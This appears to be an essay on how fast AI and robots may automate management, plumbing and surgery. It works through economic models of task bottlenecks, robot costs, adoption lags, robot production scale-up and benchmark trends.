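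The two sides disagree mainly about whether skill at checkable tasks will carry over to judgment. METR's latest results don't settle this, because they show rapid progress on checkable tasks but poor performance on judgment. Past experience suggests the skill will carry over to some extent, since AI trained mostly on text and code also got better at giving advice and holding conversations. But an AI agent that deals with customers also has to resist people trying to cheat it, and more coding practice won't necessarily help with that.

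AI will probably do most of the scheduling, reporting and routine purchasing in many large companies by the early 2030s, with fewer managers, each supervising more people. By 2035, an AI agent will more likely than not be able to run an ordinary shop or plumbing branch for a year about as well as a competent manager, with people doing the physical work. In 2040, most companies will probably still have a human manager who can overrule the AI. A large company in which no human answers for dismissals, contracts and accidents is unlikely before 2045.

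## Why does automation reach some kinds of work long before others?

Software drafts managers' reports and robots drill ceilings in new buildings, but people still run the companies and electricians still repair the wiring in old buildings. Economists had explanations for this kind of unevenness long before modern AI. These concern the work that machines leave undone, what an hour of machine work costs, how long organizations take to change, and how customers respond to lower prices.

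### The work left over

The work that machines leave to people limits how much output per worker can rise, as it did for bricklayers and radiologists. If AI did 80% of a job instantly and for free, output per worker could rise at most fivefold. At 90% the limit would be tenfold, so going from 80% to 90% would raise the limit by more than the first 80% did.

This sum leaves out quality. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model a job in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad task spoils the rest. (The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.) A perfect repair to the wrong pipe, for example, is worth nothing. The worker has a fixed number of hours and does each task better with more time. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, goes through the model step by step. If a job has n tasks and machines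 do k of them at quality θ, then

output = θᵏ × (a × h / (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where h is the worker's hours and a is the quality that each hour adds.

Suppose a job has four tasks, the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. If a quarter of the day spent on a task gives a quality of 1, a worker who divides the day equally produces an output of 1. If a machine takes over one task at quality 1, the worker can spend a third of the day on each of the others, which raises their quality to 1.33 and output to 1.33³, or 2.37. Output would rise even if the machine did its task only half as well as the worker had.

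The last task is much harder to hand over to a machine. Once machines do three of the four tasks, the worker spends the whole day on the remaining one and does it at quality 4. A machine that did it at quality 1, as the worker used to, would save the wage but cut output by three-quarters. The model assumes that quality keeps rising in proportion to the time spent on a task, which is hardly true of a pipe joint. The assumption is more plausible for a surgeon's hardest cases, or for the lawyer in EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, who takes more care over strategy once a machine reviews the documents.

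Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores, which average over tasks, overstate how many people AI will displace. Imas argues that two jobs with the same score can face opposite risks. A firm saves the whole wage only when it automates the last task, so it has more reason to invest in automating jobs that consist of a few tasks. This helps explain why investors have put tens of billions of dollars into automating driving, which is most of a taxi driver's job, and far less into soldering, which is a small part of a plumber's. Imas probably makes trucking sound too simple, because Aurora has had trouble with roadside warning devices. A reader of Imas's essay concluded that office workers might become more and more valuable until their last task is automated, and then lose their jobs almost overnight.

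Automation also depends on the order of the tasks in a job. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) finds that AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the neighboring ones. A firm can even profit from giving AI a step that a person does better, if AI does the steps before and after it. A manager's reporting contains long runs of steps that AI can do. In a repair, the steps that software can do come mostly before and after the visit, with hours of manual work between them.

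### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply similar reasoning to the economy as a whole. Their model depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential and the scarcest ones limit total output. If machines did a share s of the economy's work infinitely well, output would grow by a factor of

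(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, partly because computing power has grown enormously since 2000 while the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. This is what would happen if extra computing were a poor substitute for everything else. With σ at 0.3, infinitely good software would add less than 1% to output, and automating a third of the economy, or about half of all paid work, would add only 18%.

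The 18% figure is small partly because it leaves out any work that displaced workers go on to do. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, with no extra machines, the same model would give about 48%.

Jones and Tonetti name rewiring a renovated building and negotiating a delicate business deal among the tasks that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades. These are illustrations that their model does not establish. The model also bases its pace of automation on the past, which they measured by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". In their fastest scenario, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have, and economic growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation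 to come sooner and raise growth to at least 30% a year by then. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), thinks economists and AI company leaders disagree mostly about how much bottlenecks limit growth.

Software development is a good test because AI has greatly improved one stage of it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar programmers from the same week a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, adopters recorded 180% more changes to their code, worked on 50% more projects and released 30% more finished software. The study's estimate of σ between AI's output and the human effort that follows is 0.25, close to Jones and Tonetti's figure. On four app marketplaces, new apps became more common, but people didn't use apps more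 than before.

The study mostly covers public code, and some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing. The bottleneck could also move once AI reviews code as well as it writes it. But AI is furthest ahead in programming, so the gap between 180% and 30% is a good reason to be cautious about inferring the future of management from AI's skill at writing reports.

### The price of an hour of robot work

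A firm choosing between a robot and a person has to compare what each charges for the same amount of work. For a robot,

cost per human-equivalent hour = (price / lifetime hours + upkeep + supervision) / speed

A robot's speed is measured relative to a person's, so a robot with a speed of 0.5 takes twice as long. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot costs $50,000, lasts for 6,000 working hours and needs $5 an hour of upkeep. One person earning $40 an hour supervises five robots, which adds $8 an hour per robot and brings the total to about $21 an hour. Replacing an hour of human work then costs about $53 at a speed of 0.4 and about $36 at 0.6. If the worker being replaced also costs $40 an hour, the robot is cheaper at speeds above about 0.53.

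Some improvements matter much more than others. The table starts from the slower robot and changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the robot at 0.4 speed | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| None | $53 |
| Half the price | $43 |
| No supervision | $33 |
| Works only 2,000 hours in its life | $95 |
| Causes $5,000 of damage every 500 hours | $78 |

This robot becomes competitive when it no longer needs a supervisor, but not when its price is halved. Cheaper humanoids therefore matter less than they seem to until they can work unsupervised. The 2,000-hour row shows a problem for household trades, because a plumber's robot would spend much of its day in a van, while a warehouse robot can work several shifts. The damage row shows a problem for any robot that works near water pipes or patients.

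The formula fits surgery badly. A surgeon's time costs far more than $40 an hour, so a slow robot could still be cheaper. But a slow robot also keeps the anesthetist, the nurses and the operating room waiting, so its speed matters more than it would if the surgeon's pay were the only cost. AI that does office work is very fast and costs very little per hour, so supervision is almost the whole cost. That is why the time experts spent checking GPT-5's documents offset most of the savings.

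If the formula is right, machines should arrive first where there is the most work for them to do. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, found this pattern at AT&T, the American telephone monopoly. Operators connected calls by hand and made up more than half of the company's workforce by the 1920s. The work became much more complicated as a city's network grew, so mechanical switching saved a great deal in large cities but little in small towns. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. It replaced its last local operators, on an island off California, in 1978, although participants in Congressional hearings around 1940 had feared that it would finish within a few years.

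### Why organizations take decades

Inventors had developed mechanical switching by 1889, but AT&T waited until 1919 to start adopting it, and cost only partly explains the delay. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute much of the early delay to the number of other activities that depended on the operators. Prices, accounts, billing, equipment and customer service had all developed around them, so AT&T had to adapt the business and the machines to each other. After a city switched to dial, the local company employed far fewer operators but more engineers, mechanics and managers, and each manager supervised fewer people on average. AI could have the opposite effect on managers, as office software usually has, but this example is a reason not to assume that it will.

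Economists often describe the spread of a technology with an S-shaped curve:

share of users at time t = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the year in which half of the eventual users have adopted the technology, and b sets how fast adoption spreads. In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), the economic historian Paul David reported that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half roughly two decades later. Those figures put b at about 0.15, so going from 10% to 90% would take about 30 years. A robot that spread at the same pace would take about 31 years to go from doing 1% of repairs to doing half.

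Electric motors spread slowly because owners had built their factories around steam engines. One engine turned long shafts that ran through the building, and belts carried the power to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could lay out a single-story factory in the order of the work, but few wanted to tear down a usable building to do that.

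Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. They reported in 2010 that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and that the lags were shorter for newer technologies. This average is too long for a forecast that starts from a working robot in a rich country, because it includes many poor countries and counts from the invention, when the product may have been crude.

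In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks recalls that in 1985 he and a group in Toulouse independently found a way for a robot to correct its map when it recognizes a place it has already visited. Robots now use this method to navigate, but it took about thirty years and much cheaper computer chips to become practical. Most of that time went into making the method work, and users couldn't have adopted it any earlier. The delay is therefore evidence of slow engineering, and the electric motor is better evidence of slow adoption.

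### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of products and from their adoption. Methods can improve within months, but people, companies and laws change more slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and better AI alone can't remove that limit on adoption.

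Early evidence on generative AI seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used it by August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. Personal computers had reached only about 20% three years after IBM's first one went on sale. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures count an occasional user the same as someone who relies on AI all day. Bick and his colleagues estimated that AI was assisting with 0.5% to 3.5% of all American working hours.

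This reply is good but dated, because some fields now use AI much more deeply. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States. But programming is an unusually favorable case, since programmers like new tools and can test the results at once.

People could also try generative AI on phones and computers they already owned, without asking anyone, which won't be true of robots. Feigenbaum and Gross make a similar point about hybrid corn, which farmers adopted quickly because they could plant it without changing much else. Somebody has to build, deliver and insure every robot plumber, and a hospital has to reorganize its operating rooms around a robot surgeon. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore probably right about plumbing and surgery. Their argument is weaker for drafting and scheduling in management,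 where staff can start using AI in an afternoon, but it still applies to the decision to let AI manage people.

Many economists share their view. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists to suppose that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Even then, the economists forecast growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, with 55% of adults working or looking for work, compared with 62% today. The experts disagreed mostly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how fast AI would improve. But economists tend to trust historical averages, and no past technology has matched the AI they were asked to imagine.

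### Cheaper work can mean more workers

Automation can also raise the number of people in an occupation. Suppose it makes each worker g times as productive, and the price of the service falls in proportion. If ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which customers buy more when the price falls by 1%, then

jobs afterward / jobs before = g^(ε − 1)

If productivity doubles, employment rises by about 41% when the price elasticity of demand (ε) is 1.5 and falls by about 29% when it is 0.5. Homeowners who have been putting off repairs might buy a lot more plumbing work at half the price, but a lower price would do little to increase the number of gallbladder removals, because each patient needs only one.

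The economist James Bessen made bank tellers the standard example. American banks installed hundreds of thousands of cash machines from the 1970s onward, and the average city branch went from about 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Smaller staffs made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened over 40% more of them in cities, which almost made up for the cuts in each branch. Nationally, the number of tellers rose modestly between 1980 and 2010. Deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches in this period, so cash machines were not the only cause of the expansion.

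The number of tellers then fell from about 600,000 in the late 2000s to roughly 350,000 by 2023. Cash machines had automated one of the teller's tasks, but phone banking removed the need for most of the others, and banks closed many branches as customers stopped visiting. Bessen later found a similar rise and fall in American textile, steel and car manufacturing, where demand eventually stopped growing as fast as productivity. Teller employment was stable for thirty years, which is most of a career, but its later decline makes it weak evidence that radiologists' or electricians' jobs are permanently safe.

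A small saving can be worse for workers than a large one. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), automation could be good for workers only if the machines vastly outperform them. A robot that costs $36 an hour is cheap enough to replace a $40 worker, but it cuts the cost of labor by only $4 an hour, so customers have little extra money to spend on other people's work.

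### What each mechanism delays

A high hourly cost delays feasibility because a machine has to beat people on price as well as quality. On the figures above, a robot that solders perfectly at 0.4 of human speed would still be too expensive. Tasks that machines can't yet do well delay the feasibility of automating a whole occupation, but not the parts that machines already do well. In plumbing the remaining tasks are mostly manual, as Moravec's paradox would suggest, and in management they are mostly judgment and dealing with people.

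Slow adoption, device approval for surgical robots and licensing in the trades delay deployment without affecting whether automation is technically feasible. Tasks that a machine can't do also delay deployment, because a company may not bother to install a machine that still needs a worker beside it.

Demand mainly affects the number of jobs. It also affects deployment, though less, because each machine works more hours in a busier market and so costs less per hour of use, as in AT&T's cities.

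Plumbing automation is still delayed mostly by technical feasibility, so a robot that became twice as fast and needed no supervisor would bring it much closer. Automation of routine office management is delayed more by deployment, so a change in how companies assign responsibility would speed it up much more than a better model would. In surgery, both delays apply in full, one after the other, because trials can't start until the robot works.

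## Would near-human AI shorten the wait for physical work?

Robotaxis took 13 years to get from a convincing demonstration to a small paid service, and electric motors took decades to spread through American factories. In both cases people did nearly all of the research, engineering and planning. If AI does much of that work in future, robot plumbers and surgeons may arrive sooner than forecasts based on those delays suggest.

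The argument is that AI would first take over the desk work in research. It would then design better robots and control software, and direct the people who build robots and factories so that they work faster. Once the robots were good enough, they would help with the building and collect data for training their successors. Each step would speed up the next, so a forecast that only extended past trends would miss the acceleration.

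### What AI has sped up so far

AI has sped up the programming of robots more than any other part of robotics. In August 2025 Anthropic had two teams of its staff, none of them robotics experts, program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, and let only one team use its Claude model. Claude couldn't do the job alone then because it got stuck connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) reported in *Project Fetch* that a newer version, Opus 4.7, could do most of it. On the four tasks that both teams finished, the team without Claude took 361 minutes and the team with it took 181. Opus 4.7 took under 10 minutes by itself. It still couldn't nudge the ball home, which requires watching where the ball rolls and correcting each push.

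The gain would be much smaller over a whole project. Suppose programming takes half the time in a robotics project (an invented share) and AI does it 19 times as fast. The formula for bricklaying robots then gives a speedup of 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/19) = 1.9 for the project, and nearly all of the remaining time is physical work.

AI can also improve the software it uses to control a robot. Robocurve, an independent evaluator, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stand three bottles upright with real robot arms, and Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. Robocurve then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to develop better control tools. With these tools, Astra succeeded in all 10 attempts, the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the computing cost per attempt fell from $164 to $13, according to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. Ten attempts are too few to say much about the success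 rate, but the savings in time and money are large. In another comparison, control code from an AI agent matched or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*.

Larger jumps are possible. The blogger ameliakmichael suggests that a sufficiently capable general model could build simulations that model friction accurately, infer robot movements from existing videos, or invent a better way to train robots. Any of these could let robotics companies skip years of data collection. The blogger concedes that coding agents haven't yet sped up robotics dramatically, which may mean the field needs more physical data.

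General models have already improved abruptly on one robotics task. Robocurve's success rate at putting a block in a bowl rose from 5% with Anthropic's Fable 5 to 95% with Astra, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. But Astra pauses for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, and it is far too large to run on board a robot. It may be more useful for creating practice environments and training data for smaller, faster models.

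### An industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe how the world's output of physical goods might grow once AI can do all desk work. They expect this growth to start later than the acceleration in AI research and to be slower at first, because a company can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as it has trained one, but has to build every robot. They call their paper a rough research note and are not very confident in its methods.

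In Davidson and Hadshar's account, people do the physical work at first, wearing cameras and microphones so that AI can watch and advise them. AI also reorganizes whole firms. They estimate that better instructions could roughly double the average worker's productivity and better management could roughly triple the average firm's. Office workers moving into manual jobs could double output again. Multiplying these gives a twelvefold rise in physical output, which they round to tenfold.

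The tenfold estimate is probably too high. The best firms are productive partly because they employ the best workers and own the best equipment, so multiplying the first two gains counts some of the same advantage twice. The first gain also assumes that AI could bring an average worker close to the level of the best one in about 3,000. Former office workers would also need time to become good electricians, even with expert guidance as they worked.

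AI that directs human plumbers could even delay robot plumbers. If it lets a plumber who costs $40 an hour do twice as much, work that used to take an hour costs $20, and a robot that does the same work for $36 is no longer cheaper. The robot would still be cheaper if plumbers' pay rose as much as their output, or if better AI helped the robot as much as the plumber.

Next, robots replace workers, including those who make robots. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the number of robots would then double in about a year, even with today's physical technology. The most recent doubling took six years. They expect growth to speed up, because manufacturing costs usually fall with experience. They think the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled.

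This assumption has a large effect. Ten doublings multiply the number of robots by about 1,000. At a constant one doubling a year, they would take ten years. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, they take

(3 × 1) + (3 × 1/2) + (3 × 1/4) + (1 × 1/8) ≈ 5.4 years

The answer is 7.5 years if the change comes after every five doublings, and 2 years if it comes after every doubling. Davidson and Hadshar base the range on data from other industries because they found no trustworthy data for robots.

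Finally, they imagine microscopic machines that double in number within days or weeks, citing fruit flies as a precedent. Fruit flies show that a small creature with a brain can multiply that fast, but not that anyone can build a machine that does so and also makes goods such as dishwashers. This stage matters little for a forecast about plumbers in the 2040s.

An interview published by Forethought, the research organization behind the paper, describes another method of estimating this rate. It uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how fast an economy could copy itself if labor were free. The result is again a doubling roughly every year, even with heavy regulation. However, Forethought promotes both estimates.

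The best-known scenario with dates is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027, and in 2028 AI-directed factories in special zones with few regulations start producing robots in large numbers. The AI Futures Project has since revised the dates. The scenario depends on extremely capable AI arriving first and on governments removing obstacles to it.

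Industrial explosion arguments therefore depend heavily on when general AI arrives. If it arrives in 2032, as Metaculus forecasters expect, robot production could grow rapidly soon enough to bring forward forecasts for the late 2030s. If it arrives in 2050, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects, that growth would come too late to affect any forecast for the 2040s.

### How fast could factories build robots?

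In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) examine how quickly output could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and money were no obstacle. They estimate that manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They doubt that pace will last, because the numbers are still tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Output of robotic arms, a mature product, doubles about every eight years.

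For comparison, they looked at what happened when war suddenly raised the demand for complicated goods. The last column shows yearly growth after the shock divided by yearly growth before it.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
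| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1-fold | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| Small drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière use a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2, which leaves out rubber and drones. Leaving out drones is a bit generous, since drones have motors, batteries and chips and so resemble robots more than tanks do.

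They then suppose that demand jumps at the end of 2027, when makers are producing 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling output every nine months, which is 2.52-fold growth a year. Three years of faster growth would give

200,000 × (2.52 × 1.4)³ ≈ 8.8 million a year

200,000 × (2.52 × 2.2)³ ≈ 34 million a year

They round this to 10–30 million a year by the end of 2030.

Factories and parts would probably keep output below that. Tesla took 8 months to go from breaking ground in Shanghai to making its first trial cars, and Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is possible for a robot factory in China. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, though a company can convert an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, and 40,000 to 120,000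 staff. The floor area estimate assumes that Agility's Oregon factory, which now makes 150 to 500 robots a year, reaches 60% of its target of 10,000. However, car factories already make about as many vehicles per square foot as the estimate assumes for robots.

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers, one type of precision reducer, each year. A simple humanoid needs six, so if all of them went into humanoids, makers could build about 500,000 a year. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could increase the supply of reducers 10- to 30-fold by 2030.

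Allowing for both limits, they conclude that the world could clearly reach 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5–10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would take unusually good luck. These figures assume that a very useful robot exists by the end of 2027, which looks unlikely given the evidence from homes and building sites. The figures also leave out robots that build robots and any superintelligent AI managing the effort, either of which would speed up production.

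The larger figures also depend on the robots having simple hands. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motorized joints) in each hand, and Denain and Rivière say a design this complex could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. If the number tripled, the same supply of reducers would be enough for 1.7–3.3 million humanoids instead of 5–10 million. Simple grippers are probably good enough for warehouses, but plumbing and surgery may need complex hands.

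A simpler sum gives a sense of the time involved without assuming a sudden jump in demand. Kiplinger's *Humanoid Robots Are About to be Put to the Test* reports an estimate from Counterpoint Research that customers installed 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The time to reach 10 million a year is

years = ln(10,000,000 / 16,000) / ln(growth per year)

The number installed worldwide would reach 10 million in about nine years, in the mid-2030s, if it doubled every year, or in about six years, in the early 2030s, if it tripled every year. Counterpoint forecasts more than 100,000 installed in total by 2027, which is close to what annual doubling would produce.

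Production is less of an obstacle for one trade than for the whole economy. The United States has about 510,600 plumbers, so building one robot for each would take about four months at 1.5 million robots a year. But plumbing firms would have to outbid warehouses, which can keep a robot busy for more hours a day. American firms may also have trouble buying from the fastest builders. In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission put new humanoids, four-legged robots and their parts on an import blacklist. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck* reports that Chinese vendors expected the rule to have major effects on their business.

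### Does robot skill double every two months?

The Economist said in a late 2026 editorial, which Infobae carried in Spanish, that the ability of language models connected to robots to act in the physical world doubles every two months. It cited "one indicator" without naming it. The closest match, and probably the source, is Leet and colleagues' test of nine language models on six tabletop tasks, in which the record score doubled about every 54 days.

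That trend is based on only about three months of data, or fewer than two doublings, and it cannot continue because the top score is already too close to the maximum.

Other tests give slower rates. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) had language models control several kinds of robot, mostly in simulation. The models' combined score rose from 0.115 for Anthropic's Opus 4 to 0.389 for its Mythos Preview, which came out about ten and a half months later. That implies a doubling time of about six months. On a test of a simulated humanoid by the firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's score rose from 46.1 with GPT-6 Astra to 71.0 with GPT-6.2 Astra in under three months, equivalent to a doubling in about four and a half months. But none of the nine models in that test got any laundry into the washing machine, and a doubling time cannot be calculated for tasks where the score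 is still zero.

Small changes in a test can also matter as much as a new model. When Berman and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a cursor that it could place on the camera image to identify an object and its distance, its success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. The choice of tasks matters too. Astra briefly led a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks because it did very well on those that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number. It struggled with tasks such as putting tubes in a rack, which require precision, the skill plumbers and surgeons need most. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* points out that adding a couple of precision tasks could have put another model first.

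Software tests have a similar weakness. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that its trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. Unlike a percentage, though, which can't exceed 100, a time horizon can keep doubling.

Failure rates would be a more useful measure for robots. If a robot can't recover from mistakes, each step can fail only about 0.0005% of the time for 99.9% of 200-step repairs to succeed. A robot that starts with a 10% failure rate per step would have to reduce it by a factor of about 20,000.

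| Pace of improvement | Time to reach 0.0005% |
|---|---|
| Failures halve every 2 months | 2.4 years |
| Failures halve every 6 months | 7 years |
| Failures halve every year | 14 years |
| Brooks's rule (ten years to 99.9%, then ten per extra nine) | About 33 years |

Nobody has measured how fast failure rates fall over several years of real work, so the table shows only how much its results depend on that number. The failure rate also has to hold in customers' houses, where unfamiliar conditions can cause unexpected problems. Fauna Robotics taught a robot to walk on almost every surface, but one high-friction carpet tripped it up.

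### Experiments, patients, factories and minerals

Skeptics reply that physical experiments take time. In Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*, Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics startup Skild, said the field has a "chicken-and-egg problem", because robots need data before they can do useful work, and useful work is the best source of data. Others answer that companies can collect data in parallel. Maniformer, a Chinese company founded in February 2026, told ChinaTalk that it had collected more than a million hours of data, or about 114 years, partly by paying people about $12 per usable hour to do housework with special grippers. But parallel work doesn't shorten everything. A thousand robots can make a year's worth of pipe repairs in a few hours, but finding out whether the joints still hold after ten years takes longer, even if engineers use heat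 and pressure to age them quickly.

Early results for household tasks favor the optimists. Benjie Holson, a roboticist, devised a set of challenges for humanoids and expected the hardest to remain unbeaten for 12 to 18 months. Robots beat them within months, he told Scientific American in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, so he wrote harder ones. But such challenges only require a robot to succeed once on video, and the reliability that paying customers need comes later.

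Trials on patients are harder to speed up. AI could find suitable patients, run the trial at many hospitals at once and draft the application to the regulator. Suppose the main trial of a surgical robot needs two years to recruit patients and one more to follow them up. If AI cut recruitment to three months, the trial would take 15 months instead of three years, but AI could not shorten the year of follow-up. Engineers can use simulated patients to find where a robot is likely to fail, but regulators would need evidence from real operations that the simulations were accurate. Near-human AI would probably shorten the wait for a robot surgeon by several years, mostly by producing a capable robot sooner.

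The time needed to build factories is a weaker objection than it looks, since China can build one in under a year. The supply of minerals is less certain. Davidson and Hadshar argue that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or improved their mining. They add that the human body shows a capable "robot" can be made of common elements such as carbon and oxygen. This history is reassuring about the long run, but past economies grew by a few percent a year and never had to double their supply of magnets or copper annually. A new mine often takes more than a decade to open, so shortages could easily slow a boom for some years even if they never stop it.

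The most important objection to expecting a shorter wait is that AI has had a modest measured effect on finished work. Programmers who adopted AI tools released only 30% more software. If the gain is that small in programming, where AI is strongest, it should be smaller still in robotics. One roboticist told ChinaTalk in 2025 that solving the robot's brain would be only about 20% of the way to making a real impact. Optimists answer that these figures describe tools whose work people still have to check and finish, whereas near-human AI would do the checking too. This is a fair point, since in under a year Claude went from failing to connect to a robot dog to outpacing both human teams. But it applies much more to research than to the licensing, insurance and customer trust that come after it.

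### What to look for by 2030

| Evidence | Suggests a shorter wait | Suggests the usual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids built in 2030 | More than 1.5 million, mostly for paid work | Around 500,000 or fewer, or mostly for research and shows |
| Release of a new general AI model | Existing robots soon do better in unfamiliar homes | Each skill still needs months of new recordings |
| Robot factories | Robots do most of the assembly | Robots do only the fixed, repetitive steps |
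| Reliability in paid work | Published failure rates halve every few months | Failure rates fall slowly, or companies keep them secret |
| Robotic surgery | A main trial of an autonomous step has finished recruiting | Tests are still on animals or a few patients |

Annual doubling from 16,000 would produce roughly 500,000 in 2030, so that figure doesn't depend on better AI. The third row will offer an early test. In Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, a reprint of The Economist's briefing from November 2026, Alex Gajewski of the robotics company Pantograph argues that a robot will be able to assemble others like itself in less than two years. If none can by the end of 2028, the cycle of robots building more robots will have started later than its supporters expected. If one can, it will still matter whether it does so more cheaply than the factory's human staff.

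Evidence on reliability would be the most useful for forecasting when plumbing will be automated. Factories could be mass-producing robots in 2030 that still can't mend a pipe behind a wall. If robots failed steadily less often across hundreds of unfamiliar homes, that would be a good reason to move the forecast dates for the trades earlier.
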